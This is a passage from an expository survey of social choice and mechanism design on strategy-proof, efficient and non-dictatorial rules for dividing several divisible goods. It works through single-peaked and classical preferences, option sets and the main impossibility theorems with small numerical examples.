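# Strategy-proof, unanimous and monotonic rules for dividing several goods

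## Dividing several goods: the model and the properties asked of a rule

An allocation rule is a procedure, fixed in advance, that takes people's stated preferences and returns a division of the goods. Such rules are studied in social choice and mechanism design, two related branches of economics. Only the people themselves know what they want, so the rule has to rely on their reports, which may be dishonest. Someone who wants seven hours in a laboratory may ask for ten in the hope of getting seven. Much of the theory is therefore about rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting. When there are several goods, combining this requirement with others that look harmless can force the rule to give one fixed person whatever that person wants.

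In most practical cases, money cannot settle the division. *Strategy-proof package assignment* (Erlanson and Szwagrzak, 2014) considers a hospital or an academic department that hands out packages of tasks, workloads and support staff, with cash transfers limited or impossible. *Fractional Assignment with ℓ1 Preferences* (Kawase, Suksompong and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of time split between a gym, a laboratory and a study space, or between research, teaching and paper reviewing. In cases like these a person may well want a mixture, and can have too much of any one thing.

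### A small case and some notation

Suppose a buying cooperative has ordered 10 kilos of flour and 6 litres of oil for two members, Ana and Ben. Nothing can go back to the supplier, so they must take all of it between them. A bundle is a pair of amounts, with flour listed first. If Ana gets (6, 2), then Ben gets (4, 4).

In general there are $n$ agents and $m$ perfectly divisible goods, with supplies $\Omega = (\Omega_1, \dots, \Omega_m)$, here (10, 6). A division gives each agent $i$ a bundle $x_i$, and it is feasible if the bundles add up exactly to the supply, $\sum_i x_i = \Omega$. Agent $i$ has a preference $R_i$ over bundles; $x \, R_i \, y$ means $i$ likes $x$ at least as much as $y$, and $x \, P_i \, y$ means $i$ strictly prefers $x$ to $y$. A profile $R = (R_1, \dots, R_n)$ lists everyone's preferences, and $R_{-i}$ is the same list without $i$'s entry. A rule $f$ assigns a feasible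 division to every profile, and $f_i(R)$ is the bundle agent $i$ receives.

The equality $\sum_i x_i = \Omega$ means that the whole supply must be handed out. Some models allow waste and require only that the bundles add up to no more than the supply. This makes little difference when everybody wants more of everything, since an efficient rule would not throw anything useful away. It makes a great deal of difference when people can have too much. If Ana and Ben together wanted only 5 of the 6 litres of oil and could discard the sixth, a rule could simply give each of them the amount they wanted.

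### Two kinds of preference

If the flour and oil are free and keep well, Ana and Ben each want all of both. This is the traditional assumption in the theory of exchange. Momi (2017), in *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with many goods*, calls a preference classical when it is continuous, strictly convex and strictly monotonic. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. Strict convexity means that a blend of two equally good bundles is better than either. Strict monotonicity means that more is always better, so every agent's favourite bundle is the whole supply $\Omega$.

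Suppose the cooperative now charges a fixed price of 6 euros a kilo for flour and 8 euros a litre for oil. An extra kilo of flour is worth $13 - x$ euros to Ana when she already has $x$ kilos, and an extra litre of oil is worth $10 - y$ euros when she has $y$ litres. Both values stay positive over the whole range, so she would always want more if the goods were free. At these prices she wants only 7 kilos of flour and 2 litres of oil, because at those amounts an extra unit is worth exactly what it costs. Ben's values are $11 - x$ and $14 - 2y$, so his ideal amounts are 5 kilos and 3 litres. Together they want 12 kilos of flour, which is 2 more than is available, and 5 litres of oil, which is 1 less than is available.

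*A Characterization of the Uniform Rule with Several Commodities and Agents* (Morimoto, Serizawa and Ching, 2010) gives the general version of this story. Agents hold money as well as goods. Their preferences are linear in money, strictly convex in the goods, and separable, meaning that what an agent wants of one good does not depend on how much they hold of another. When prices are fixed from outside, the preferences that remain over the goods alone have an ideal amount of each good. Ordinary preferences can therefore lead to ideal amounts when prices cannot adjust to match demand with supply, even if nobody dislikes having more of a good.

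The exact condition on preferences is the following. A preference $R_i$ is *multidimensional single-peaked* if there is a bundle $p(R_i)$, the peak, such that for any two different bundles $x$ and $y$,

$$\text{if for every good } \ell \text{ either } p_\ell(R_i) \le x_\ell \le y_\ell \text{ or } y_\ell \le x_\ell \le p_\ell(R_i), \text{ then } x \, P_i \, y.$$

In words, if $x$ lies between the peak and $y$ for every good, the agent prefers $x$ to $y$. With two goods, the bundles between the peak and $y$ form a rectangle with those two points at opposite corners. If Ana's peak is (7, 2) and $y$ is (4, 5), she prefers every other bundle in the rectangle, edges included, to (4, 5). Barberà, in *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*, uses the same picture for votes on options with several attributes, where a point lies between two others if it is in the smallest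 box containing both.

The definition does not settle comparisons outside the rectangle. Ana may prefer (6, 2), which is a kilo short of flour, to (7, 3), which is a litre over on oil, or the other way round. Anno (2008), in *Second Best Efficiency of Strategy-proof Allocation Rules*, relies on a lemma that if $x$ does not lie between a given peak and $y$, then some admissible preference with that peak ranks $y$ above $x$. The class of admissible preferences is thus large, which makes strategy-proofness demanding, since it must hold for all of them.

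Under this definition, 7 kilos is the best amount of flour for Ana however much oil she gets, because the bundle with 7 kilos lies between her peak and every other bundle with the same amount of oil. The definition therefore excludes a baker who needs flour and oil in a fixed proportion and would want less flour if oil were short.

### Strategy-proofness, efficiency and dictatorship

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no agent can ever get a bundle they prefer by misreporting. In symbols, for every profile $R$, every agent $i$ and every alternative report $R'_i$,

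$$f_i(R) \; R_i \; f_i(R'_i, R_{-i}).$$

Ana's honest report must be at least as good for her as any other report, whatever Ben reports, so she doesn't need to guess his preferences or how strategic he is. Erlanson and Szwagrzak also mention fairness as a reason for this requirement. When people can manipulate a rule, those who act strategically gain at the expense of those who report honestly.

Many sensible-looking rules are not strategy-proof. Morimoto and colleagues use the example of the proportional rule, which divides each good in proportion to the ideal amounts. If everyone reports honestly, Ana gets $10 \times 7/12$, or about 5.83 kilos of flour, and $6 \times 2/5 = 2.4$ litres of oil. If she instead claims an ideal of 10 kilos of flour but tells the truth about oil, she gets $10 \times 10/15$, or about 6.67 kilos of flour, and the same 2.4 litres of oil. The new bundle lies between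 her peak and the old one, so she prefers it no matter how she weighs flour against oil.

A rule $f$ is *efficient* if, at every profile $R$, no feasible division makes some agent better off than $f(R)$ does without making another agent worse off. Formally, there is no feasible $y$ with $y_i \, R_i \, f_i(R)$ for every agent $i$ and $y_j \, P_j \, f_j(R)$ for at least one agent $j$.

With several goods, an allocation can be inefficient even if no transfer of a single good would improve it. Suppose Ana has (6, 2) and Ben has (4, 4). Both are a kilo short of flour, so moving flour in either direction hurts one of them. Ana has exactly the oil she wants and Ben has a litre too much, so moving oil to Ana hurts her, and moving it to Ben hurts them both. But both gain if Ben gives Ana half a kilo of flour and half a litre of oil together, which leaves Ana with (6.5, 2.5) and Ben with (3.5, 3.5).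 Measured in euros relative to getting their peaks, Ana's loss falls from 0.50 to 0.25 and Ben's from 1.50 to about 1.38. Ana accepts some unwanted oil to get more flour, and Ben gives up flour to get rid of oil. Whether such a transfer exists depends on how each of them trades one good off against the other, which can't be determined from their peaks alone.

A *dictatorial* rule always gives one fixed agent their favourite bundle. When more is always better, the dictator $i$ gets $f_i(R) = \Omega$ at every profile, and everyone else gets nothing. When agents have ideal amounts, the dictator gets $f_i(R) = p(R_i)$ at every profile, and the others get what the dictator does not want. For two agents, Anno writes the rule as $(p(R_1), \Omega - p(R_1))$. If Ana is the dictator, she takes (7, 2) and Ben gets the remaining (3, 4), although he would have liked (5, 3).

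Such a rule is strategy-proof, because Ana gets her favourite bundle by telling the truth and Ben's report has no effect. For two people it is also efficient, because any other division moves Ana away from her peak. If a third member, Cleo, joins, the rule must also specify how Ben and Cleo divide the remainder. One way is to let Ben choose next and give Cleo what is left, which makes the rule a serial dictatorship.

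### Option sets

There is a second way to look at strategy-proofness, and most of the proofs in this literature run through it. Fix what everybody except agent $i$ reports, and collect all the bundles that $i$ could obtain by varying their own report:

$$O_i(R_{-i}) = \{\, f_i(R'_i, R_{-i}) : R'_i \text{ is an admissible preference} \,\}.$$

This is the agent's *option set*. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022) call it a menu in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*. The other agents' reports determine what is on the menu, and the agent's own report selects from it. Under Ana's dictatorship, her menu contains every possible bundle and Ben's contains only one.

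**A rule is strategy-proof exactly when each agent always gets a best bundle in their option set.** Gonczarowski and colleagues credit this result to Peter Hammond (1979) and prove it for matching. Anno states it for the division problem and calls the proof, which is short, obvious.

Suppose first that the rule is strategy-proof, and take any bundle $x$ in $O_i(R_{-i})$. By the definition of the option set, some report $R'_i$ gives $i$ the bundle $x$. Strategy-proofness then implies $f_i(R) \, R_i \, x$. Since $x$ was arbitrary, the bundle $i$ gets by telling the truth is at least as good for $i$ as every bundle in the set.

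For the other direction, suppose that an honest agent always gets a best bundle in the option set. A false report also leads to some bundle in that same set, because the set depends only on what the others say. So the false report cannot lead to anything better. (The wording is "a best bundle" because two bundles may tie.)

Under the proportional rule, Ana can gain by misreporting her peak. With Ben's report fixed at (5, 3), she can reach any combination of up to 6.67 kilos of flour and up to 4 litres of oil. The best point for her in that rectangle is (6.67, 2), which she gets by reporting a peak of (10, 1.5). Reporting her true peak gives her (5.83, 2.4), which is also in the rectangle but is worse for her.

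Anno discusses an odder rule that passes the test. Ana and Ben each get half of every good, unless Ana likes getting the whole supply at least as much as half of it and Ben likes getting nothing at least as much as half. In that case Ana gets everything. Depending on Ben's report, Ana's option set contains either the half share alone or both the half share and the whole supply. Similarly, Ben's contains either the half share alone or both the half share and nothing. Each gets the option they like best, so the rule is strategy-proof, and it is not dictatorial. It is also rather insensitive to preferences. At the preferences given above, both prefer half to the alternative, so each gets (5, 3).

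When agents have ideal amounts, every bundle is the peak of some admissible preference, so a strategy-proof rule must give an agent their peak whenever it is in their option set. When more is always better, option sets can become very small. Momi calls a rule alternately dictatorial if it always gives everything to a single agent, though not necessarily the same one at each profile. If such a rule is strategy-proof, each agent's option set contains only the whole supply or only the empty bundle, because an agent who could get either would lie whenever their honest report led to the empty bundle. Agents therefore cannot affect whether they receive everything by changing their own report.

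### Which combinations leave room?

Strategy-proofness by itself is easy to satisfy. Equal division ignores the reports, so it is strategy-proof and has no dictator. But it gives each agent (5, 3) even when both would prefer a different division.

Requiring full efficiency removes that fault but brings back dictatorship. Amorós (2002), in *Single-peaked preferences with several commodities*, showed that with two agents and two or more goods, every strategy-proof and efficient rule is dictatorial. This holds even though people who can have too much of a good are less at odds than people who always want more. With two agents, a strategy-proof rule without a dictator must therefore divide the goods inefficiently at some profiles.

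That leaves the rules between equal division and dictatorship. The problem is to find which combinations of strategy-proofness, efficiency or something weaker, and orderly responses to change still allow a rule without a dictator. The rest of this report relies mainly on two conditions. *Unanimity* requires that everyone receive their peak whenever the peaks together exactly use up every good, for example, when Ana's peak is (7, 2) and Ben's is (3, 4). *Replacement monotonicity*, on which Bonifacio (2015) builds, requires that if a change in one agent's preferences does not lower that agent's share of a good, no other agent's share of it rises, and conversely. Equal division satisfies replacement monotonicity but not unanimity. Ana's dictatorship over Ben satisfies both, so the two conditions do not exclude dictators. They are useful because, unlike full efficiency, they may also admit other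 rules.

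## Full efficiency when more is always better

The oldest results concern ordinary exchange, where people own goods, want more of everything and trade. Leonid Hurwicz published the first in 1972. As Serizawa (2002) states it in *Inefficiency of strategy-proof rules for pure exchange economies*, no rule for two agents and two goods is strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational if it must work for a sufficiently wide class of classical preferences. A rule is individually rational if nobody ends up worse off than if they had kept what they brought.

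### Gaining from a market by understating demand

Let flour and oil be free again, and measure each as a share of the stock, so that the supply is (1, 1). Ana and Ben each own half of the flour and half of the oil, and they can trade. Both have standard Cobb–Douglas preferences, so the utility of $x$ units of flour and $y$ units of oil is $x^a y^{1-a}$, where the weight $a$ lies between 0 and 1. A person with weight $a$ spends the fraction $a$ of their wealth on flour at any prices. Ana's weight is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2.

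One obvious rule asks for the weights and carries out the trade that a competitive market would produce. Let a unit of oil cost 1 and a unit of flour cost $p$. Ana and Ben each have wealth $(p+1)/2$, and if they report weights $a$ and $b$, they together want exactly the available flour when

$$p = \frac{a+b}{2-a-b}.$$

With honest reports, the price is 1. Ana gets (0.8, 0.2) and Ben gets (0.2, 0.8), so Ana trades 0.3 units of oil for 0.3 units of flour.

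If Ana reports a weight of 0.7 instead, the price of flour falls to about 0.818 and she gets about (0.778, 0.273). She buys slightly less flour than before, 0.278 units, but gives up only 0.227 units of oil for it. Her utility, measured by her true preferences, rises from 0.606 to 0.631, while Ben's falls from 0.606 to 0.574.

Her whole option set is easy to write down in this case. Against Ben's honest report, a reported weight of $a$ gives her

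$$\left(\frac{a}{a+0.2},\ \frac{1-a}{1.8-a}\right).$$

The best point on this curve for Ana's true preferences is (0.75, 0.333), which gives her a utility of 0.638. She reaches it by reporting 0.6. Her lie also makes the division inefficient, because she would still give up to 1.78 units of oil for another unit of flour, and Ben would accept anything above 0.67.

By Hurwicz's theorem, every rule that is efficient and individually rational when everybody is honest, including the market rule, can be manipulated in some situations. The theorem does not cover rules that ignore who owned what, such as those a cooperative might use for a joint purchase. These include dictatorship and any other rule that sometimes leaves a person worse off than with their half. The theorem leaves open whether such a rule could be strategy-proof, efficient and fairer than dictatorship.

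### The two-agent theorem

Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin took up that question in 1979, replacing individual rationality with the much weaker requirement that no agent be a dictator. According to *Strategy proofness and Pareto efficiency in quasilinear exchange economies* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2014), Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin proved the impossibility for two agents when all strictly convex and monotone preferences are admissible, including discontinuous ones. Zhou (1990), in *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies*, removed the need for discontinuous preferences by proving that with two agents, two or more goods and classical preferences, every strategy-proof and efficient rule is dictatorial.

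The idea behind the theorem is easiest to see through option sets. Fix Ben's report and let Ana's preference vary with a weight $a$, as above. Write $x(a)$ for the bundle she gets, $u_a$ for her utility and $u_B$ for Ben's. Suppose for now that $x(a)$ changes smoothly with $a$ and that both of them always get some of each good. If the rule is strategy-proof, an honest Ana cannot gain by moving a little way along her option set in either direction, so

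$$\nabla u_a(x(a)) \cdot x'(a) = 0.$$

If the rule is efficient, Ana and Ben must be willing to trade flour for oil at the same rate, since otherwise both could gain from a further trade. In symbols, the gradient of $u_B$ at Ben's bundle $\Omega - x(a)$ is proportional to $\nabla u_a(x(a))$. It follows that

$$\frac{d}{da}\, u_B(\Omega - x(a)) = -\nabla u_B(\Omega - x(a)) \cdot x'(a) = 0.$$

Ana's report therefore cannot affect Ben's utility. Every bundle in her option set leaves Ben on the same indifference curve, and she in effect gets the bundle she likes best among those that keep him there. Momi likewise describes a two-agent option set as the inverted image of the other agent's upper contour set, the set of bundles that agent likes at least as much as a given one. The market rule does not meet this condition, since Ana's lie lowered Ben's utility.

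By the same reasoning, Ben's report cannot affect Ana's utility. So each person's utility depends only on their own preference. An efficient rule cannot satisfy this condition, and considering just two weights is enough to show why.

Suppose both have weight 0.8. Two people with the same Cobb–Douglas preference divide the supply efficiently only if each gets the same share of the flour as of the oil, so Ana gets $(s, s)$ and Ben gets $(1-s, 1-s)$, with utilities $s$ and $1-s$. If both have weight 0.2, Ana gets some $(t, t)$ and Ben gets $(1-t, 1-t)$, with utilities $t$ and $1-t$. Now let Ana have weight 0.8 and Ben 0.2. Ana's utility must still be $s$ and Ben's $1-t$. But people with different tastes can always improve on such a division by trading, as Ana and Ben did when their utilities rose from 0.5 to 0.606 each. An efficient division must therefore give them utilities that add up to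 more than 1, so $s + 1 - t > 1$, or $s > t$. If instead Ana has weight 0.2 and Ben 0.8, the same argument gives $t > s$, which contradicts $s > t$.

The argument breaks down only if one person already has everything, because then there is nothing left to trade. That case is dictatorship. (The published proofs also have to deal with rules that jump as reports change and with divisions at the edge of the feasible range, which the sketch above assumes away.)

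### Narrower classes of preferences

An impossibility theorem is stronger when it holds for a smaller set of preferences, since agents then have fewer false reports available. A planner who knows something about people's tastes can rule out some reports, but for two agents this has mostly failed to avoid dictatorship. James Schummer showed in 1997 that dictatorship is still unavoidable when preferences are strictly convex and homothetic, meaning that the ranking of two bundles does not change if both grow in the same proportion. That proof relied on goods that complement each other strongly, so Schummer also proved the result for linear preferences, under which an extra unit of a good is worth the same however much of it one has. Biung-Ghi Ju (2003) obtained dictatorship for quasilinear preferences and for those with a constant elasticity of substitution, and Kazuhiko Hashimoto did the same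 for Cobb–Douglas preferences in 2008.

Goswami and colleagues went further. In the two-good version of their model, each agent's utility is $\theta_i \sqrt{x_i} + y_i$, so a single positive number $\theta_i$ determines the agent's preferences. Proofs in this field usually bend an agent's indifference curve upwards around the bundle the agent receives, and strategy-proofness then implies that the agent keeps the same bundle. This method does not work for such a narrow class, because two different indifference curves can cross at most once.

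They used auction theory instead. Oil enters utility in the same way as money, so one can treat the amount of oil as a payment. Let there be one unit of flour and two agents who both keep some oil. Efficiency requires the flour to go where it maximises $\theta_1\sqrt{x_1} + \theta_2\sqrt{x_2}$, which gives $x_i = \theta_i^2/(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$. Strategy-proofness then determines the oil almost completely. Agent 1 must get $\theta_2\sqrt{x_2}$ plus an amount $h_1(\theta_2)$ that does not depend on agent 1's own report, and the same holds for agent 2 with the indices exchanged. The total is

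$$y_1 + y_2 = \sqrt{\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2} + h_1(\theta_2) + h_2(\theta_1),$$

and it has to equal the supply of oil at every pair of reports. That would require the square root to be a function of $\theta_1$ plus a function of $\theta_2$. If it were, its values at (3, 3) and (4, 4) would have the same sum as its values at (3, 4) and (4, 3). The first two add up to about 9.90 and the last two to 10, so the oil cannot balance.

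The calculation covers only cases where nobody runs out of oil. Goswami and colleagues' complete theorem for two agents also covers the other cases, and it holds even if the admissible values of $\theta_i$ all lie above, or all lie below, some fixed positive number.

### The exception for fixed proportions

Antonio Nicolò found in 2004 that dictatorship is avoidable when people have Leontief preferences, meaning that they want goods in a fixed proportion and get no benefit from a surplus of any one good. Goswami and colleagues report that fixed-price trading is both strategy-proof and efficient with such preferences.

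Ana and Ben each start with half of each good, and the rule fixes the price of flour at one unit of oil before anyone reports. Ana wants flour and oil in the proportion 8 to 2, so at this price she would like to buy 0.3 units of flour and reach (0.8, 0.2). Ben wants the proportion 4 to 6, so he would like to sell 0.1 units and reach (0.4, 0.6). The rule carries out the smaller of the two trades, which gives Ana (0.6, 0.4) and Ben (0.4, 0.6). If both want to buy flour, or both want to sell it, they don't trade.

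Ana cannot gain by lying, because only Ben's report determines the most she can buy, which is 0.1, and she would be worse off buying less. Ben gets exactly what he wants at this price.

The division is also efficient. Ben's bundle has his preferred proportion, so he gains only if he gets more of both goods, and any loss of flour hurts him. Ana has more oil than she can use and needs flour, which only Ben can supply. If Ben had Cobb–Douglas preferences, Ana could give him enough extra oil to make up for the lost flour, but with Leontief preferences no amount of oil is enough. An efficient division therefore no longer requires the two to trade off flour and oil at a common rate, so the main step in the argument behind the two-agent theorem fails. The exception depends on preferences that are neither strictly convex nor strictly monotonic, so it does not contradict Zhou.

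### Three or more agents

Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein had already shown in 1981 that the two-agent theorem does not extend to three agents. Their rule uses one person's report, say Cleo's, to decide which of the other two gets everything. If Cleo likes three quarters of the flour with one quarter of the oil at least as much as the reverse, Ana gets the whole supply. Otherwise, Ben does.

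Ana and Ben have no influence on the outcome, and Cleo gets nothing whatever she reports, so nobody can gain by lying. The rule is efficient because giving anyone else a useful amount would make the person who has everything worse off. It isn't dictatorial, because who gets everything depends on Cleo's report.

This rule is a disappointing escape from dictatorship, because two people still get nothing at every profile and Cleo's tastes affect only which of the other two gets the goods. But it is a counterexample to a three-agent version of the theorem, and it rules out a straightforward extension of the two-agent proof. One person's bundle determines the other's when there are only two agents, but here Cleo can change what the others receive without changing her own.

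*Toward general impossibility theorems in pure exchange economies* (Kato and Ohseto, 2002) defines the rule for any number of agents. The rule divides the admissible preferences into $n-1$ groups, one for each of the first $n-1$ agents. If agent $n$ reports a preference in group $i$, agent $i$ gets everything, so agent $n$ always gets nothing. Zhou had called a rule inversely dictatorial if some agent always gets nothing, as happens under a dictatorship, and conjectured that with three or more agents every strategy-proof and efficient rule is inversely dictatorial.

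Kato and Ohseto disproved the conjecture for four or more agents. In their construction for four, each person's report counts as "flour" or "oil" according to the same comparison Cleo made above. Ana, Ben and Cleo form a ring, and Dan stands outside it. A member of the ring gets everything if the next member reports "oil" and the third reports "flour". If nobody in the ring qualifies, Dan gets everything.

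| Ana's report | Ben's report | Cleo's report | Who gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| either | flour | oil | Ana |
| oil | either | flour | Ben |
| flour | oil | either | Cleo |
| flour | flour | flour | Dan |
| oil | oil | oil | Dan |

A person's report doesn't matter in the rows where that person gets everything, so nobody can get the goods by lying. Dan's report has no effect in any row. Yet each of the four can get everything, which refutes Zhou's conjecture.

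No such rule exists for three agents, as Kato and Ohseto prove in a few lines. Suppose that a strategy-proof rule always gives everything to one person, and that Ana gets everything at the profile $u = (u_1, u_2, u_3)$, Ben at $u'$ and Cleo at $u''$. Since nobody's own report can change whether they get the goods, Ana also gets everything at $(u''_1, u_2, u_3)$. Cleo gets nothing there, so she also gets nothing at $(u''_1, u_2, u'_3)$, where only her report differs. Similarly, Ben gets everything at $(u'_1, u_2, u'_3)$, so Ana gets nothing there and therefore nothing at $(u''_1, u_2, u'_3)$. Cleo gets everything at $(u''_1, u''_2, u'_3)$, so Ben gets nothing there and therefore nothing at $(u''_1, u_2, u'_3)$. Nobody gets anything at $(u''_1, u_2, u'_3)$, which contradicts the assumption that one person always gets everything.

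All of these rules are bossy, meaning that an agent can change what others receive without changing their own bundle. Cleo can do this in the three-agent rule. In the ring, if everyone reports "flour" and Ana switches to "oil", the goods go to Ben instead of Dan, and Ana still receives nothing.

An alternately dictatorial rule that is strategy-proof and non-bossy must be dictatorial. Suppose Ana gets everything at some profile. By strategy-proofness, she still gets everything if she changes her report, and anyone else who changes their report still gets nothing. In the second case, non-bossiness keeps everybody else's bundle the same, so Ana still gets everything. Any other profile can be reached by changing the reports one at a time, so Ana gets everything at every profile.

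### Is every efficient strategy-proof rule alternately dictatorial?

After their counterexample, Kato and Ohseto asked whether any strategy-proof and efficient rules existed besides the alternately dictatorial ones, which were the only ones known. A rule that sometimes split the goods between two people would be far more attractive than one that always gave everything to one person, even if that person varied.

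Momi (2013), in *Note on social choice allocation in exchange economies with many agents*, gave three partial answers. No efficient and strategy-proof rule gives every agent positive consumption at every profile. Any efficient and strategy-proof rule that is also non-bossy is dictatorial. With three agents, every efficient and strategy-proof rule without a dictator is of the Satterthwaite–Sonnenschein type, so its outcome depends only on the preference of one agent who always gets nothing. Zhou's conjecture therefore holds for three agents, although it is false for four.

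The proof for three agents gives two of them the same preference and treats them as a single agent. The third agent's option set then has the same inverted shape as in the two-agent case. This argument is hard to extend to larger groups. In 2017, Momi used a different method to prove that every efficient and strategy-proof rule is alternately dictatorial if there are at least as many goods as agents.

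The condition on the number of goods comes from linear algebra. At an efficient division, everyone who gets some of each good trades the goods off at the same rates, which can be read as prices. If preferences are homothetic, the prices determine the proportions in which each person holds the goods, though not how much each person gets. Momi calls these proportions the agent's consumption direction. At a flour price of 1, the direction of an agent with Cobb–Douglas weight 0.8 is (4, 1), and that of an agent with weight 0.2 is (1, 4). These two directions add up to (1, 1) only if each is scaled by 0.2, which gives (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8).

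The same argument works for any number of agents if their directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. One person's bundle then determines the prices, which determine everyone's direction and therefore everyone's bundle, and this is what makes the two-agent case tractable. But there cannot be more independent directions than goods. If Cleo and Dan join with weights 0.5 and 0.4, their directions at a price of 1 are (1, 1) and (2, 3). When Ana has (0.4, 0.1), the remaining (0.6, 0.9) could all go to Dan, or Ben could get (0.1, 0.4) and Cleo (0.5, 0.5). Ana's bundle therefore no longer determines what the others get.

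With independent directions, the proof is by contradiction. If some agent gets a bundle that is neither empty nor the whole supply, then near this bundle the agent's option set is the smooth surface of a strictly convex set. The surface's exact shape is unknown, unlike in the two-agent case, but these properties are enough to trace how the agent's bundle, and therefore every other agent's, responds to small changes in the agent's preference. Some of the resulting divisions violate efficiency or strategy-proofness, so every agent must get all or nothing.

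In 2020 Momi removed the condition on the numbers of goods and agents. The new proof needs a tight link between only two people's bundles. If everyone except Ana and Ben has the same consumption direction, and this direction, Ana's and Ben's are all different, then Ana's bundle determines Ben's bundle and the total that goes to the rest. The proof doesn't depend on how the rest share that total.

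Such a profile is hard to reach by giving all the others the same preference, one person at a time. If a person who gets nothing changes their report, all the goods may pass to someone else, as they do when Cleo changes hers in the three-agent rule. Efficiency and strategy-proofness both allow such a jump, and the argument then has no positive bundles left to work with. Momi therefore used preferences that agree only over a limited range of proportions between the goods. This leaves enough freedom elsewhere to ensure that at least one of the agents gets a positive bundle smaller than the whole supply. The proof adds agents to the group with partly identical preferences until it includes everyone, and then derives the contradiction.

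For classical preferences, this settles Kato and Ohseto's question for any number of agents and any number of goods from two upwards. Together with the remarks on option sets above, it also implies that a rule is efficient and strategy-proof exactly when it always gives everything to one person and nobody's own report affects whether they are that person. With two agents, one must be a dictator, because Ana's report cannot affect whether she gets everything and so cannot affect whether Ben does, and the same is true of Ben's report.

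Momi's theorem leaves open the case of three or more agents with preferences from some narrower classes, such as Cobb–Douglas. Its proof repeatedly replaces a preference with one whose indifference surface bends more sharply around a given bundle, and these classes contain no such replacements.

If the planner knows roughly what each person wants, the rule needs to work only for preferences close to a given profile. Non-dictatorial rules can then exist even for two agents. Suppose Ana and Ben can each do without one of the goods, and Ana certainly values flour more highly relative to oil than Ben does. Always giving Ana all the flour and Ben all the oil is efficient, and it is strategy-proof because it ignores the reports. If we rule out such edge cases by assuming that everybody needs some of every good, the rule must again be an alternate dictatorship whenever there are at least as many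 goods as agents. With more agents than goods, the most recent work on this local problem left open whether an efficient, strategy-proof rule could guarantee everyone a minimum amount. No such rule can do so if everyone's preferences range over the same local set.

### What the extra conditions add

Most earlier results for many agents proved impossibility by adding a further condition, and the general theorem shows how these results are related. Serizawa extended Hurwicz's theorem by keeping individual rationality. According to Goswami and colleagues, this version covers any number of agents and goods, and any class of preferences that contains all homothetic ones. Kato and Ohseto mention a parallel result of Serizawa's that instead requires symmetry, which means that two agents with the same preference must get bundles they find equally good.

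In 2003 Serizawa and John Weymark assumed nothing about ownership or equality, only a minimum consumption guarantee. This requires the length of everybody's bundle, as a vector, to be at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ at every profile. They proved that no efficient and strategy-proof rule offers such a guarantee. As Goswami and colleagues point out, this means that somebody gets almost nothing at some profile, but it leaves open what the rule does at the others. Momi's 2013 result uses an even weaker condition, that everyone get a positive amount, which may become arbitrarily small as preferences vary.

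Each of these conditions excludes rules that give everything to one person, so the impossibilities follow immediately when every efficient and strategy-proof rule has that form. For classical preferences, the extra conditions therefore rule out only unequal rules that few people would want to use.

The other group of conditions limits how agents can affect one another. For three or more agents, Goswami and colleagues obtain dictatorship by adding non-bossiness and a mild form of continuity, which prevents the division from jumping when the numbers $\theta_i$ change slightly. They could not determine whether continuity is necessary. Their result requires only a small class of quasilinear preferences and extends to every larger class of classical preferences that contains it. They also reprove the impossibility of a minimum guarantee for the small quasilinear class. In *Strategy-proofness in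 private good economies with linear preferences*, Cho and Thomson (2023) prove another impossibility result for linear preferences, which are also a small class.

In 2006, Serizawa instead strengthened strategy-proofness. The stronger condition also excludes joint lies by two people that help at least one of them, hurt neither, and give neither a reason to betray the other. This is enough to imply dictatorship. The Satterthwaite–Sonnenschein rule fails the condition because Cleo can agree to misreport so that Ben gets everything instead of Ana, which helps Ben and doesn't hurt Cleo. Goswami and colleagues object that it is unclear how two people could coordinate such a lie if their preferences are private information. The objection has some force against the condition as a description of likely behaviour, although in this example Cleo only has to know that Ben would like the goods.

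### Keeping honesty and giving up efficiency

Dropping efficiency allows rules other than alternate dictatorship. In *Strategy-Proof Exchange*, Jackson and Barbera (1995) characterise the strategy-proof rules for exchange, and Momi notes that they impose individual rationality instead of efficiency. These rules let people trade only in a finite number of proportions specified in advance, and the number of possible proportions increases with the number of agents.

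The fixed-price rule from the Leontief example is the simplest case. Ana and Ben again start with half of each good and trade flour for oil one for one, but now they have Cobb–Douglas weights on flour of 0.8 and 0.4. Ana wants to buy 0.3 units of flour and Ben wants to sell 0.1, so they trade 0.1 and end with (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), as before. Neither is worse off than at the start, and neither can gain by lying.

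With these preferences, however, the same division is inefficient. If Ana gave Ben another 0.06 units of oil for 0.04 units of flour, her utility would rise from about 0.553 to 0.564 and Ben's from about 0.510 to 0.518. The rule cannot allow this trade, because Ana would give 1.5 units of oil per unit of flour and the rule fixes the price at 1. If the price could rise whenever buyers wanted more than sellers offered, Ana would again have a reason to understate her demand.

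This loss can persist even in a large market, because a lie that gains very little still violates strategy-proofness. When fifty people like Ana trade with fifty like Ben under the competitive rule, one Ana who reports 0.7 instead of 0.8 moves the price only from 1 to about 0.996. Her utility falls from 0.606 to about 0.592, so this particular lie no longer benefits her. Hammond (1998) notes that competitive exchange is both efficient and strategy-proof in smooth economies with a continuum of agents, where no individual can affect prices. But Jackson and Barbera's results imply that a sequence of growing finite economies cannot approach this ideal if every rule along the way must be strategy-proof, individually rational, non-bossy and anonymous (independent of people's names), and must hand out exactly what is available.

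When goods are traded in fixed proportions, no one gains by lying, because each person chooses only how much to trade. Ana can move only along a straight line through her starting bundle. Her preferences are strictly convex, so this line has a single best point for her, and bundles get worse as she moves away from it in either direction. She therefore has an ideal amount to trade, just as she had ideal amounts to buy when the cooperative charged fixed prices.

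## One good with an ideal amount

In the 1970s and 1980s, economists studying markets with rigid prices needed rules for rationing buyers or sellers when demand and supply did not match. They knew that under some of these rules nobody had a reason to lie. Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, generalized rationing to the problem of dividing all of a fixed amount of one good or task among people who each have an ideal amount of it.

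Suppose the cooperative has 12 hours of shop work to cover each week at a fixed hourly wage. Ana wants to work 2 hours, Ben 5 and Cleo 8. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each is better off with more hours up to their ideal amount and worse off beyond it. In this setting, unlike in the exchange economies above, a rule can be strategy-proof, efficient and fair.

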